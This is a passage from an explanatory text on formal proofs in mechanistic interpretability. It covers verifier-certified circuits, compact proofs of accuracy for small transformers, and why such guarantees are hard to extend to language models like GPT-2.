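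On the harder indirect object prompts with distracting clauses, the certified circuit scored 91% and GPT-2 Small scored 79%. Certified circuits therefore seem to perform well on shifted data, but on these prompts, as on DoubleIO prompts, the circuit scored higher than the model it is meant to match.

### Proofs about the neighbourhood of an input

A guarantee about behaviour requires a different tool, a neural network verifier. This program calculates limits on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to find circuits that provably match a model throughout such regions. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ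 by more than a chosen tolerance. Starting from the full model, they remove a component whenever the proof still succeeds without it.

They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of the verifier. All the verified circuits match the model throughout the region, because the search accepts only circuits that do.

| Images | Circuits from sampling that match throughout the region | Time with sampling | Time with the verifier |
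|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The verified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 on the digits, for example. Hadad and colleagues also used the verifier to address the dependence on ablation. They required the circuit to match the model for all values the ablated components could produce on inputs in a region. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement in only 33–63% of cases.

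These are small vision models, and the regions surround particular images. A proof about one photograph of a stop sign covers a second photograph of a stop sign only if the second lies within the same region.

The limitation is more severe for text, which changes in whole tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 Small on 60 indirect object prompts. They let every number in every token's initial vector vary by up to ε and tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same. At ε = 0.0005, they could prove this for head 0.10 on every prompt, but for head 0.1 on only 1.7% of them. For head 0.10, the proof still succeeded on 95% of prompts at ε = 0.001 but failed at ε = 0.002.

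This reveals a difference between two heads with the same label, although a failed proof does not show that the attention actually moves, because the calculation may be too conservative. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is also only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest vector for another token. The proof therefore covers infinitely many inputs, but the original sentence is the only one that corresponds to real text.

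Larger models also take more computation and have looser bounds. In GPT-2 Medium, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 2,700 seconds. Beyond the first layer, their practical method estimates some of the error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so those results are not strict proofs.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used regions that do contain other sentences. The regions included the vectors of each word's synonyms and everything between them. They studied networks that break a model's vectors into features, like the one used for the Haiku heads. Even after they retrained one such network for GPT-2 to be more robust, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. Some of the instability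 comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

Their verifier can't track a region through the whole model either. They build a new region at each layer from the vectors that altered sentences produce there, so the proof covers each layer separately but not the computation from the text to that layer.

### Proofs from the weights of a small transformer

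A proof can cover every input if the model and its task are small enough. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLPs. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the unnormalised attention it receives by about 3.4.

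There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the model's structure. For the input 12, 31, 50, 7, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7. Because the head averages what it reads, a model that is right on all these simpler sequences must also be right on the original. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

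Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all the numbers well below the largest one and assume that the head copies whichever would harm the output most. The researchers call this pessimal ablation because it assigns the worst possible value, rather than the average, to the part of a model that an explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models | Arithmetic operations, roughly |
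|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that the proof guarantees changes. The last two rows show how that guarantee can weaken. A proof might require the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing each term separately is quick, but it may use y = 10 in the first term and y = 50 in the second, which is impossible for a real input. If g depends mostly on y, one can move its average for each y into the first term and leave only a small remainder in the second. This change alone doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

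Unexplained remainders in the weights are a bigger problem. The table that determines the head's attention is a product of four matrices, and its strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next, so attention depends almost entirely on size. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices in this way and assumed that the remainders combined as badly as possible, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

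For example, a hundred independent errors of +0.1 or −0.1 usually add up to about 1 in either direction, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If the model's right answer leads by 5, the errors will almost never change its answer, but a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10. A tighter bound requires an explanation of why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

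The looseness of a bound can also measure how much an explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Across the 151 models, proofs of the same kind tended to give tighter bounds when attention depended more purely on size.

### Proofs that separated rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 small networks, without attention heads, to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier studies had explained networks of this kind in different ways.

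The proof starts by building an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly. For each input, it then compares two quantities:

- the lead of the right answer over its closest rival in the idealised network
- the most that the difference between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead

If the first is larger, the real network must also be right. Under Wu and colleagues' new explanation, changing the inputs of the idealised network only relabels its outputs, so a single run establishes the lead for all 14,400 inputs. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

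The explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When the researchers inspected that half, they found that many of the networks differed from the explanation in identifiable ways. One earlier explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

Causal experiments had not exposed that weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to support this explanation, but on a network where it could not be true, and got results in the same direction. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than passing those experiments. A bound of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

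### The distance to a language model

The first obstacle is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ prompts of 15 tokens. The shortcut for the largest-number task does not work for deeper models, because it requires attention scores that depend only on pairs of tokens and their positions, and scores in later layers depend on more than that.

The unexplained parts are also much larger. Copy suppression doesn't account for 23.1% of head 10.7's average effect, and a proof could not use that average. It would have to assume that the unexplained part behaves as harmfully as possible on every input, and do the same for the other 143 heads and the MLPs. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. That might produce useful figures for larger models, but the figures would no longer be guaranteed.

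Finally, a proof needs a formal statement of what the model should do. "Output the largest number" defines the right answer for every input, but no such rule defines the right continuation of an arbitrary web page. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by proving that a circuit matches the model, as Hadad and colleagues do, because the model's own output is then the standard. They still have to define the inputs, and nobody has formally defined the Mary-and-John task to cover every possible wording.

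Descriptions of heads need the same precision. "Suppresses copying" would have to become something like "on every text, the token this head attends to most is among the ten tokens whose logits it lowers most". This stricter claim is probably false for head 10.7, because its weights show exceptions for words such as "of" and "the".
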